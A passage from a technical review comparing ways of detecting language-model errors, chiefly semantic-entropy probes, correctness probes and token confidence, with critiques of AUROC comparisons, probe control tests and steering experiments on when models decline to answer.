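Token probability and agreement among samples can conflict with each other as well as with correctness. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) uses both measures to sort errors into four types.

| | Samples disagree | Samples agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token confidence | Drift: only agreement flags the error | Entrenched: neither flags it |
| Low token confidence | Confabulation: both flag it | Knotted: only token confidence flags it |

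The drift and knotted types occur because the two methods measure slightly different things, even though an answer with a high probability should turn up in most samples. A model can express one meaning in many wordings, each with a low probability. It can also produce a long answer in which nearly every token is predictable except the one that matters, so the average token probability is high even though that one token changes from sample to sample.

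Chauhan tested three models, Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four datasets. For each model and dataset, he took the agreement measure and the token measure that best predicted errors, and chose the cut-off for each that best separated right answers from wrong ones. The two measures then disagreed on 21% to 42% of the wrong answers, so using one instead of the other to label a probe's data would change the labels on that share of the errors.

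The evidence that particular kinds of question produce particular types of error is weaker. For PopQA questions about popular subjects, 53% to 87% of answers fell in the entrenched cell, as Chauhan predicted. But these percentages include correct answers, which also fall in that cell when a model gives them consistently and with high probability. There were also only 45 of these questions.

Chauhan also predicted that unanswerable questions from the SelfAware dataset would produce entrenched errors. The models made up an answer to about nine in ten of these questions. The share of entrenched answers was 62% for Llama, 72% for GPT-4o and 71% for Gemini. The GPT-4o and Gemini figures don't test the prediction, because the agreement measure used for those models gave every question the same value, so the sorting depended on token confidence alone.

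Detectors did very badly on these questions. For GPT-4o, 13 of 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5, and the AUROC of the model's own true-or-false check fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331. Chauhan also trained a probe on Llama's last-layer hidden states to predict whether its TriviaQA answers were correct. The probe scored 0.72 on TriviaQA and 0.44 on SelfAware. Probes on two earlier layers reached 0.63 and 0.61 on SelfAware. Because just 36 of the 500 responses were acceptable, only the 0.63 was clearly better than chance after correcting for the number of layers tested.

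Chauhan calls this a blind spot, but a change in the label may explain some of it. A correct response on TriviaQA names the right person or place, while a correct response to an unanswerable question is one that doesn't make up an answer. The probe learned to predict the first kind of correctness, but its score on SelfAware measures how well it predicts the second.

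## Semantic-entropy probes compared with correctness probes

Kossen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes trained on semantic entropy detected wrong answers better on unseen datasets than probes trained on correctness, even though the semantic-entropy labels were made without an answer key. Later studies have found cases where correctness is the better training label.

### The 2024 study

Kossen and colleagues took questions from TriviaQA, NQ Open, SQuAD and BioASQ. After seeing five worked examples, four models answered as briefly as possible, in about 15 characters on average. In a separate setting, two 70-billion-parameter models answered in a sentence of about 100 characters.

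To label each question, the team computed the semantic entropy of ten answers sampled at temperature 1 and applied their variance-minimising cut-off. They trained each type of probe on 2,000 examples for short answers and 1,000 for sentences.

The semantic-entropy probes predicted semantic entropy well. On short answers, probes reading the last token of the answer had AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and dataset, and did better in later layers. On sentence-length answers, performance more often peaked in the middle layers, perhaps because the final layers mostly hold information about the next token.

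Semantic-entropy probes on Llama-2-7B scored very highly on BioASQ, even in early layers. Kossen and colleagues think this is because BioASQ has many yes-or-no questions, whose answers have few possible meanings and therefore low entropy. A probe can use the question format to predict low entropy without any information about the model's uncertainty. For example, if 30 of 100 questions are yes-or-no and all have low entropy, while the other 70 are split evenly between high and low entropy, a probe that detects only the format gets an AUROC of 0.73.

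To check that the probes were not relying on such cues, the team added passages containing the answers to TriviaQA questions. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78% and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates, which had clustered around a 90% chance of high entropy, fell too, although the probe had never seen a question with a passage. (The 26% is puzzling, because the paper elsewhere gives this model 64.8% on TriviaQA.)

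The question stayed the same, so the probe must have responded to something other than the question. But accuracy changed along with entropy, so a probe that predicted correctness could also have passed this test. The probe might also lower its estimate when given any passage, and a test with an irrelevant passage would have shown whether it does.

The main comparison was how well each probe detected wrong answers. The table shows the semantic-entropy probe's AUROC minus the correctness probe's, in hundredths, with the standard error across datasets and the layers each probe used.

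| Model | Answers | Grader | Lead, familiar data | Lead, new datasets | Layers, entropy probe | Layers, correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Short | Word overlap | 2.8 ± 1.4 | 10.5 ± 3.5 | 28–32 | 12–16 |
| Phi-3 Mini | Short | Word overlap | 2.1 ± 0.8 | 9.9 ± 2.9 | 21–25 | 25–29 |
| Llama-2-7B | Short | Word overlap | −0.5 ± 2.6 | 7.7 ± 1.3 | 28–32 | 18–22 |
| Llama-2-70B | Short | Word overlap | 1.3 ± 0.7 | 7.9 ± 3.0 | 76–80 | 75–79 |
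| Llama-2-70B | Sentence | GPT-4 | −1.9 ± 7.5 | 2.2 ± 0.4 | 74–78 | 76–80 |
| Llama-3-70B | Sentence | GPT-4o | −2.0 ± 2.1 | 6.2 ± 1.9 | 76–80 | 31–35 |

The two types of probe performed similarly on data like their training data. On new datasets, the semantic-entropy probe outperformed the correctness probe for every model, but it did not perform as well as semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

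### Whether semantic entropy is a better target

Kossen and colleagues suggest that semantic-entropy probes transfer better because their label is internal to the model. As evidence, they note that semantic-entropy probes predicted semantic entropy with a higher AUROC than correctness probes predicted correctness. They argue that the comparison is fair because AUROC does not depend on how common each class is.

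However, AUROC depends on other properties of the label. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a probe's score is hard to interpret without two reference points. The floor is how well simple inputs already predict the label, and the ceiling is how well the full input could predict it. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one experiment, Garg trained small models to combine the results of simulated studies. When the simulated data changed, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so its score fell because the data had become less informative.

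A probe's baseline and maximum AUROC can both differ between semantic entropy and correctness. The yes-or-no questions in BioASQ raise the baseline for semantic entropy, because a question's format helps predict it. Chance lowers the maximum for correctness. For example, suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each question in the easy half of a dataset and a 20% chance in the hard half, and semantic entropy is low throughout the easy half and high throughout the hard half. A probe that separates the halves perfectly has an AUROC of 1.0 against semantic entropy but only 0.80 against correctness.

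In this example, training on either label would produce the same probe. The higher AUROC shows that semantic entropy is easier to predict, but it gives no reason to expect a semantic-entropy probe to find errors better.

Kossen and colleagues also suggest that correctness probes learn cues specific to their training dataset, such as a subject on which the model happens to do well. This explanation fits the table better, because if semantic entropy were simply a cleaner label for the same signal, its probes should also have clearly outperformed correctness probes on familiar data.

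### Other differences between the two probes

The two probes often used different layers, which could also have affected the result. But for Llama-2-70B with short answers, the layers were nearly the same and the semantic-entropy probe still led by 7.9 points. For Llama-2-70B with sentence-length answers, the team also removed examples with intermediate entropy from only the semantic-entropy probe's training data. They did not do this for Llama-3-70B, where the lead was larger.

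The grader is a more likely contributor. Mistakes in word-overlap grading affected the training labels of the correctness probes but not those of the semantic-entropy probes, and a pattern of mistakes learned from one dataset may not carry over to another. For Llama-2-70B, the only model in both settings, the semantic-entropy probes' lead on new datasets was 7.9 points with word-overlap grading and 2.2 with GPT-4 grading. However, answer length also changed between the settings, and the lead for Llama-3-70B was still 6.2 points with GPT-4o grading.

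### Probes on misconception questions

*The Confidence Manifold* reports that probes trained on semantic entropy failed to separate right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, a dataset of common misconceptions. The paper gives no AUROC for these probes. Probes trained on correctness had AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.97 across eleven models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters.

Semantic entropy on these questions was close to zero for both right and wrong answers, so a probe had little variation to learn from. Srey and colleagues prove a general limit in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*. If *I* is the mutual information between a score and correctness, in nats, and *q* is the share of answers that are right, then

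|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √(*I* / (2*q*(1 − *q*)))

If half the answers are correct and *I* = 0.005, AUROC must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The same range applies to a probe that reproduces the entropy exactly. An imperfect probe could fall outside this range by picking up something else in the hidden state that predicts errors.

The set-up also favours correctness labels. Each of the 817 questions comes with a right and a wrong answer, neither written by the models, and the probe reads the hidden state at the end of whichever answer the researchers supply. Semantic entropy is usually computed per question, so both answers would get the same label, and a probe that predicted it perfectly would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5 at telling right answers from wrong ones. This may not be the whole explanation, because the paper reports different average entropies for right and wrong answers.

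Supplied answers can also make errors easier to detect. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, a detector built from Qwen2-7B's hidden states scored 0.957 on supplied answers but only 0.688 on the model's own choices. One likely reason is that the model rates many supplied wrong answers as implausible, but chooses a wrong answer only when it rates that answer as the most plausible. The team also had Qwen2-7B write its own answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions, but reported no AUROC for them because the two graders disagreed too often.

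The table compares two ways of detecting errors in Qwen2-7B. Reading hidden states outperformed the self-check mainly on misconceptions. The self-check is the probability the model gives to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. The hidden-state method compares the distance from an answer's hidden state to the average for right answers with its distance to the average for wrong ones, and it performs about as well as a linear probe.

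| Method | TruthfulQA | SciQ | FEVER | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-check | 0.477 | 0.952 | 0.931 | 0.925 |
| Hidden states | 0.929 | 0.967 | 0.963 | 0.914 |

The methods scored within about 0.03 of each other on the three standard datasets. This comparison did not include semantic entropy, so it doesn't show how entropy labels would have done on standard questions.

### How well correctness probes transfer

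*The Confidence Manifold* reports, as Kossen and colleagues did, that correctness probes transfer poorly when trained on one dataset. The table gives AUROCs for five instruction-tuned models, averaged over SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. For joint training, each probe was trained on several datasets and tested on a held-out one.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA only | Joint training |
|---|---|---|
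| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |

Joint training barely helped the three GPT-2 models, which reached only 0.50 to 0.56. They are smaller than the other models and had no instruction tuning, so either difference could be the reason.

The averages leave out HaluEval, where probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47. A new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99, so the hidden states did contain the information. The paper attributes the failure to the two probes' weights being nearly perpendicular (absolute cosine 0.08). But near-perpendicular weights do not explain a score as low as 0.18. A probe whose output was unrelated to correctness would score about 0.5, so 0.18 means that the TruthfulQA probe mostly ranked wrong answers above right ones.

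Reducing the number of inputs also helped. On Qwen2-7B, compressing the hidden state from 3,584 numbers to the five combinations most related to the training label raised transfer AUROC by 0.10 to 0.14. Kossen and colleagues instead joined the hidden states of five layers, so a probe for Llama-2-7B had 20,480 inputs and at most 2,000 training examples. Their semantic-entropy and correctness probes both had this imbalance, but it may have hurt the correctness probes more if their labels reflected more quirks of the dataset.

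It is unclear whether semantic-entropy probes would still outperform correctness probes trained on several datasets. Kossen and colleagues state in their appendix that they trained each probe behind their summary results on a single dataset, but a caption for their layer-by-layer curves describes training on every dataset except the one tested. If the caption is right, semantic-entropy probes kept their lead when both kinds of probe were trained on several datasets, at least for Llama-2-7B.

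How much performance a correctness probe loses on new data also depends on the model and the probe's inputs. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, probes for Llama beat always guessing the more common class by 18.9 percentage points on familiar data and by 15.2 points on other datasets. For Gemma and Qwen, the average advantage became negative on the other datasets. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) found that hidden-state probes lost 0.299 AUROC on new domains, while a probe on the entropy of attention patterns lost 0.131. The attention probe did no better on the new domains than an average of its inputs, which needs no training.

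*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested what transfers when a correctness probe is applied to a new domain. For each maths or film question, Lu sampled eight answers, kept one right and one wrong, and asked the model whether it believed each was correct. The informative cases were those where the model confidently rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one.

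For four models, Lu computed the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong answers in one domain, then used it to score answers in the other domain that the model had misjudged. In all eight comparisons, wrong answers that the model endorsed tended to score higher than right answers that it rejected. Lu took the hidden states from before the request for a judgement, so the request cannot have caused this.

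This is better evidence than the AUROC comparison that signals internal to the model transfer well, because a direction fitted to correctness followed the model's own judgement. But that judgement is not semantic entropy. The test also uses only cases where the judgement is wrong. On most questions the judgement agrees with correctness, so a probe that follows it could still catch many errors.

### The winner changes with the model

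Phillips and colleagues compared the labels on four newer models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA (medical exam questions), and had a language model grade the answers. Both probes read the last token of the question, and the semantic-entropy probe used a median split. The table gives the AUROC for detecting wrong answers on TriviaQA. The last column is the rank correlation between sampled semantic entropy and the correctness probe's score.

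| Model | Sampled semantic entropy | Semantic-entropy probe | Correctness probe | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.813 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.888 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.752 | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.729 | 0.750 | 0.50 |

Sampled semantic entropy did better than the correctness probe for Llama but worse for Qwen. The evidence for this reversal is moderate. Each test set had only 150 questions, and the two gaps, 0.071 and 0.044 in opposite directions, differ by about twice the standard error of that difference if the four scores are independent.

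Those comparisons are with entropy from ten samples. The correctness probe beat the semantic-entropy probe in nine of twelve tests (every model on TriviaQA and MedicalQA, and Qwen on BioASQ). Many of these gaps are within sampling error. All the tests used familiar data, so they don't measure how well the probes transfer.

Because the two signals correlate only moderately, Phillips and colleagues combined them with a logistic regression. Adding sampled semantic entropy to the correctness probe raised AUROC in all twelve tests. The paper also describes consistent gains over entropy alone, but in its detailed results, adding the probe to sampled semantic entropy lowered AUROC in seven of the twelve tests. For Ministral on MedicalQA, AUROC fell from 0.772 to 0.628.

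These losses may come from fitting the combination on the correctness probe's predictions for questions the probe was trained on. The probe looks more accurate on those questions than it is, so the regression probably gave it too much weight. The paper mentions this as a mild bias. Fitting on predictions for held-out questions would avoid it.

Combining the semantic-entropy and correctness probes takes less compute because it needs no sampling. The combination beat each probe in nine of twelve tests, but it beat both in the same test only six times.

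### Deciding which questions to answer

Phillips and colleagues also tested the scores in a system that answers only when the estimated risk of error is below a threshold. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting selective risk against coverage as the threshold rises gives a risk–coverage curve.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets four wrong. Scores A and B each rank the answers from least to most risky. The errors are in positions 4, 7, 9 and 10 under score A, and in positions 3, 8, 9 and 10 under score B.

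| Answers given | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Selective risk, score A | 0% | 0% | 20% | 29% | 40% |
| Selective risk, score B | 0% | 33% | 20% | 14% | 40% |

Both scores have an AUROC of 0.83, but they suit different users. Someone who accepts no errors can use three answers with score A or two with score B. Someone who accepts a 15% error rate can use three with score A or seven with score B.

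The area under the curve, here the average selective risk over all ten coverage levels, is 0.189 for score A and 0.208 for score B. Even a perfect ranking would have an area of 0.113, because it must eventually include the errors as coverage increases. The study therefore subtracts 0.113 and reports the excess, 0.076 for A and 0.095 for B.

A user also needs to set the threshold without knowing which new answers are wrong. Phillips and colleagues used a separate calibration set to find the most lenient threshold that kept the error rate at or below a target *α*. They then measured the error rate *R*(*α*) on the test set. Target calibration error is the average gap:

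TCE = average of |*R*(*α*) − *α*|

They averaged the gap between the target and actual error rates over targets from 5% to 30%. For example, if targets of 5%, 10% and 20% led to error rates of 12%, 14% and 21%, the gaps would be 7, 4 and 1 percentage points, and the TCE would be their mean, 0.04. The measure penalises error rates below the target as much as those above it, although users get more errors than promised only when the rate is above the target.

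The table gives averages over the four models on TriviaQA. Lower is better in the last two columns.

| Method | AUROC | Excess area | TCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled semantic entropy | 0.826 | 0.094 | 0.084 |
| Semantic-entropy probe | 0.745 | 0.122 | 0.083 |
| Correctness probe | 0.801 | 0.103 | 0.061 |

Sampled semantic entropy has the best AUROC, while the correctness probe has the best TCE. The correctness probe's lead over sampled semantic entropy on TCE is due to Gemma, whose TCE was 0.215 with sampled semantic entropy and 0.074 with the correctness probe. Averaged over the other three models, sampled semantic entropy had the better TCE, at 0.041 against 0.057 for the correctness probe.

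TCE is also hard to interpret when a system declines every question. The study then uses the model's error rate over all questions as the TCE, so the system gets a high TCE despite making no mistakes. This is apparently why six of the seven methods have the same TCE of 0.657 for Gemma on MedicalQA.

The risk–coverage curves reveal a weakness of entropy that AUROC can hide. Suppose 60 of 100 questions have zero entropy and the model gets 12 of these wrong. No threshold can separate the 60 questions because they all have the same score. The system therefore cannot get its error rate below 20% except by declining every question. For Ministral on BioASQ, the entropy-based methods could not get below 15% errors while answering a useful share of questions. Methods that included the correctness probe could, because the probe gives different scores to questions with the same entropy.

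### Training a probe on the model's self-assessment

The choice is not limited to correctness and semantic entropy. *Clustered Self-Assessment* computes a label as follows:

1. Sample several answers to a question and group them by meaning.
2. Turn the groups into the options of a multiple-choice question and add "None of the above".
3. Give this question to the same model and record the probability it assigns to the option containing its main answer.

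Like semantic entropy, this label needs no answer key. But a model that gives the same answer every time can still get a low score if it puts its probability on "None of the above".

The team used 70% of TriviaQA to train linear probes on this probability, either unrounded or rounded to 0 or 1. They tested the probes on the rest of TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. For Qwen2.5-32B, the probe trained on the unrounded probability did about as well as a correctness probe on TriviaQA. On Natural Questions, it did substantially better than both the correctness probe and the semantic-entropy probe.

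However, the study compared the probes by Brier score, which measures calibration as well as ranking. This puts the semantic-entropy probe at a disadvantage because it predicts the chance of high entropy, which can differ from the chance of an error even when the ranking is good. Miscalibration could also worsen the correctness probe's score if the model is less accurate on Natural Questions. If a probe predicts an 80% chance of success on average and only 50% of answers are right, the mismatch alone adds at least 0.09 to its Brier score. AUROCs would show whether the new label also improves ranking on unfamiliar questions.

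### What explains the conflict

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different things.

| | Kossen and colleagues | *The Confidence Manifold* | Phillips and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of answers | The model | The dataset | The model |
| Correctness labels | Word overlap or GPT-4 models | Supplied with the answers | Language-model judge |
| Samples for semantic entropy | 10 at temperature 1 | 5 at temperature 0.7 | 10 at temperature 1 |
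| Test of semantic-entropy probes | Familiar and new datasets | Misconceptions | Familiar datasets |
| Better at detecting errors | About equal on familiar data, semantic-entropy probe on new data | Correctness probe | Correctness probe in 9 of 12 tests |

Entropy labels failed on TruthfulQA largely because of the data. The questions lead models to make confident errors, and pairing right and wrong answers to the same question removes most of the differences that entropy could detect. The failure is therefore weak evidence about how entropy labels perform on ordinary questions that a model answers in its own words.

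The grading method may explain part of the difference on familiar data. The two probes performed almost equally well in the 2024 study when answers were graded by word overlap. When a language model graded the answers, the correctness probe led by an average of 0.056 on TriviaQA and 0.049 on MedicalQA, but the two were level on BioASQ. The models and the token position also differed, so they could also explain the difference.

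The two later studies in the table did not test semantic-entropy probes on new datasets, so they don't contradict the main result of the 2024 study. Semantic-entropy probes could transfer better because of the grader, because correctness labels contain dataset-specific cues, or because semantic entropy is internal to the model. A study separating these explanations would need to train both probes on the same answers, with a reliable grader and with one or several training datasets.

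The differences between models are also unexplained. Correctness probes transferred well for one small Llama model but badly for Gemma and Qwen models. Sampled semantic entropy beat the correctness probe for some models but not others.

Even the quality of the entropy labels varies, for unclear reasons. Phillips and colleagues found that sampled semantic entropy detected Qwen3 4B's errors on TriviaQA with an AUROC of 0.844. Srey and colleagues tested a closely related model on the same dataset and got 0.498, no better than guessing. When they learned a mapping from entropy to the chance of being right, AUROC rose to 0.651. A mapping can raise AUROC only by changing the order of the scores, so in their data the chance of an error did not always rise with entropy.

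## Control tests and interventions on the model

A high AUROC shows that something in the hidden state predicts the label, but doesn't identify it. The probe may detect the model's uncertainty, or it may have learned which topics the model tends to get wrong, or its score may be partly due to chance. Control tests can exclude some of these explanations, and interventions can test whether the model uses the signal.

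### Controls for a probe

| Control | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Train the probe on shuffled labels | A probe this flexible would score well on any labels |
| Train a classifier on the words of the question | The question's wording predicts the label without the model |
| Train a probe on the input embedding | The signal is already in the last token, before the model has processed anything |
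| Score the model's outputs, such as token probabilities | The probe only repeats what the outputs already show |
| Test on types of question left out of training | The probe learned cues that hold only for its training questions |

A probe with thousands of inputs and a few hundred examples can fit almost any labels, even random ones. To check for this, researchers shuffle the labels among the training questions, fit a new probe and test it on held-out questions, where its AUROC should be close to 0.5. Mishra and colleagues, who trained correctness probes on medical exam questions, got 0.488 with shuffled labels and 0.73 to 0.80 with real ones. The comparison slightly favors the real labels, because 0.488 is an average over layers and the other figures come from the layer that did best on the test set. With 200 test examples, the best of about 15 layers could reach 0.57 by chance, which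 is still far below 0.73.

Shuffling breaks every link between questions and labels, so a probe that relies only on the topic passes this control too. To test for that, researchers train a classifier on the words of the question alone, often using TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* compares probes on Qwen3-1.7B with the best of four such classifiers, some of which also use the question's subject area and expected difficulty. The probe's accuracy was 2.4 percentage points higher for predicting correctness and 7.4 points higher for telling refusals from wrong answers. How much the hidden state adds therefore depends on the label. It also depends on the model, since a correctness probe on Llama 3.2 3B beat the classifiers by 21 to 25 points on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA.

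Small margins over these classifiers mean little, because picking the best of 29 layers could by itself raise the Qwen probe's score by a point or two. Word counts are also crude features, and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found on TriviaQA that a classifier with better text features can beat hidden-state probes for most models.

The medical dataset controls for question wording because each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. A classifier given only the question would therefore score exactly 0.5. The wording of the answers could still give clues about which one is right.

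The input embedding is the vector for a token before any layer has processed it. Ghosh and colleagues fitted probes to the embedding of the last prompt token and required an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.60. If every prompt ends with the same token, the probe gets the same input each time, so its AUROC must be exactly 0.5. A higher score can indicate a fault, such as the leak of output tokens in their early code. They dropped one combination of model and question group because it scored 0.634. The model in that combination received raw text without a chat template, so its prompts may have ended in different tokens.

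This control doesn't exclude cues from the question's wording, because the last token's embedding contains nothing about the earlier words. Averaging the embeddings of all the question's tokens would be a stricter test.

Comparing a probe with output-only baselines shows whether reading the model's hidden states improves the ranking. On average over four writing styles, the medical probes beat agreement among samples by 0.06 to 0.11 AUROC and the average entropy of the output tokens by 0.13 to 0.31. The strongest baseline was the self-check, the model's probability of "Yes" when asked about the answer. The probe beat it by 0.04 to 0.05 on the two smaller models but only matched it on the two larger ones.

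Testing on held-out question types shows whether the probe relies on cues specific to its training questions. When Mishra and colleagues trained on seven medical specialties and tested on eight others, AUROC fell by only 0.03 on average. Applying the main probe to two other collections of exam questions lowered AUROC by 0.12 and 0.21. So the probe doesn't depend much on the specialty, but does depend on something about the dataset. Rewriting 100 questions from the harder collection in the style of the training data left AUROC at 0.56, which rules out question format as the cause. The team suspects that the drop comes from how the wrong options were written, but they reached this explanation by elimination.

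### How early a probe can predict semantic entropy

Ghosh and colleagues applied several of these controls when they tested their hypothesis that probes for semantic entropy become informative at earlier layers for factual recall than for reasoning. They treated a probe as informative from the depth at which its AUROC reaches 0.65. They ran the test twice but preregistered only the coarser version.

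| | Pre-registered test | Later sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Depths tested | 5 | 21 |
| Rule for onset | 0.65 at one depth | 0.65 at two depths in a row |
| Combinations of model and question group that passed the controls | 22 | 24 |
| How much later reasoning came | 13.6 points of depth | 21.3 points of depth |
| 95% interval | 2.3 to 27.3 | 9.7 to 33.1 |
| Permutation test | p = 0.052 | p = 0.004 |

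The pre-registered test narrowly met its pass rule. Onsets could take only three values, and excluding two results on school maths reduced the gap to 6.1 points. The team designed the finer sweep after seeing these results, so its p-value is weaker evidence than the same p-value from a planned test.

In the finer sweep, the average onset was at about 7% of the model's depth for recall and 28% for reasoning. But in 9 of the 11 recall combinations, the probe at its onset did not beat a word-count classifier, so the signal in the first two layers may come from the wording of the question rather than from a representation of whether the model will recall the fact consistently.

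The study's results suggest that question wording also explains much of the difference in depth. The word-count classifier had an AUROC above 0.65 in 18 of the 24 combinations, including all 11 for recall. In 14 of those 18, the probe's onset was at 5% of depth, the earliest possible. In the other six combinations, where word counts scored below 0.65, the onset never came that early. The team could not explain why five reasoning combinations had onsets at 5%, but word counts alone scored above 0.65 in all five. Where wording alone can pass that threshold, the probe's onset doesn't measure when the model has worked something out.

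Deeper layers added information beyond the words of the question. For recall, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for a baseline using counts of the question's words. For school maths the figures were 0.71 and 0.55, so the probes scored lower there but beat the baseline by more. Both margins are somewhat inflated, because the team picked the best of 21 depths on the same questions used for scoring.

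### Whether confidence drives the decision to answer

A probe that passes every control shows only that the hidden state contains the information, which the model may never use. An intervention tests whether the model uses it by changing the hidden state and checking whether behaviour changes too, as in the experiments where steering raised or lowered stated confidence.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, studied whether confidence determines when a model declines to answer. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model in four phases:

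1. The models answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The team recorded the probability of the chosen option, after recalibrating it on other questions, and asked for stated confidence separately.
2. The models saw the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline.
3. The team steered Gemma's hidden states on 500 questions from phase 2.
4. The models had instructions to decline whenever their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%.

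In phase 2, GPT-4o declined 56.6% of the questions. Its option probability from phase 1 predicted which ones, with an effect about ten times that of question difficulty or content. In all four models, option probability and stated confidence each helped predict declining after controlling for the other. This held for stated confidence even though it predicted correctness poorly, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for option probability.

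Steering had a large effect. Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

That result is less surprising than it looks. Kumaran and colleagues computed the steering direction from phase 2 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. They averaged the hidden states for 25 questions where declining was far less probable than the chosen answer, then subtracted the average for 25 where declining was nearly as probable. The direction therefore partly represents a preference for answering over declining. Gemma also used greedy decoding, so it declined exactly when the fifth option was the most probable.

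A further analysis attributes 67% of the steering effect to a shift of probability from the option to decline toward the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But under greedy decoding, that shift in probability is almost the same as declining less often. The team took the steering direction from phase 2 to match the setting where they applied it. A direction from phase 1, where declining was not an option, would be a stronger test of whether confidence itself drives the decision.

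Phase 4 varied the confidence threshold in the instruction instead of changing the hidden state. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, and confidence from phase 1 still predicted which questions they declined. However, they did not follow the instruction exactly. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o was as likely to decline as to answer when the threshold was only 46%. The original wording had little effect on Gemma, so the team tried 20 paraphrases and used the one under which it always declined at a threshold of 100%.

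### A signal can drive behaviour and still miss errors

The team also fitted linear probes to Gemma's hidden state just before its answer in phase 1. The probes explained 58% of the variance in option probability and 39% of the variance in stated confidence, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59. A probe at the end of the question, before the options appeared, explained almost none of the variance in either confidence measure. The signal therefore does not come from the question's wording, though it could come from the wording of the options.

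The low score for correctness probably doesn't reflect a flaw in the probe. Option probability itself reached only about 0.62, so Gemma seems to have had little information about which of its answers were right. A probe trained on Gemma's confidence could predict well when Gemma would decline to answer but still detect errors poorly.

When steered most strongly towards low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right. When steered most strongly towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. Declining far more often raised its accuracy on the questions it answered by only 5.5 percentage points.

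After the team controlled for both confidence measures, the hidden state still predicted which questions Gemma would decline in phase 2, with an AUROC of 0.77. Question difficulty and the spread of probability over the four options explained little of this. The remaining signal is unidentified, and training a probe on either confidence measure would not train it to detect that signal.

### Making a model uncertain on purpose

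Interventions can also produce training data. If a model gets nearly every available question right, a probe has few examples of uncertainty to learn from. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) deliberately impaired models, trained correctness probes on them, and then applied the probes to the original models.

They impaired the models either with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the attention computation, or with unlearning, which is further training that raises the model's error on chosen questions, here 11,679 science questions. They trained the probes on 1,000 easy questions and tested them on hard science questions from two datasets, GPQA and MMLU-Pro. With three models and two token positions, this gave 12 settings. For comparison, they also trained probes on the unimpaired models and probes to predict whether questions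 from AmbigQA were ambiguous.

The table averages the published AUROCs over the six settings for each token position.

| Source of uncertainty in training | Better Brier score than the ordinary probe | Mean AUROC before the answer | Mean AUROC after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None added (ordinary probe) | – | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Dropout | 11 of 12 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Unlearning | 10 of 12 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
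| Ambiguous questions | 8 of 12 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The Brier scores are weak evidence for Hager and colleagues' conclusion that induced uncertainty resembles natural uncertainty. The ordinary probes were trained almost entirely on right answers and were badly overconfident on hard questions, so any training data with more errors would lower their predictions and improve their scores there. Predicting 50% for every answer gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is better than the dropout probes' score in 8 of the 12 settings. On an easy test set, where the models got at least 93% of answers right, the dropout probes scored worse than the ordinary ones in five of six settings, as one would expect if they had mainly learned to predict lower probabilities.

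AUROC is a better test of whether induced errors resemble natural ones, because lowering every prediction by the same amount doesn't change it. When applied after the answer, dropout probes ranked real errors nearly as well as ordinary probes did, so the induced errors share something with natural ones. But the induced errors were no better as training examples than the few natural errors in the easy questions.

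Training on ambiguous questions gave almost no ability to rank answers. Hager and colleagues attribute this to the difference between ambiguity and missing knowledge. Their explanation is plausible, but the ambiguous questions also came from a different dataset and had a different label, so the experiment can't isolate the cause.

### States that a model never enters

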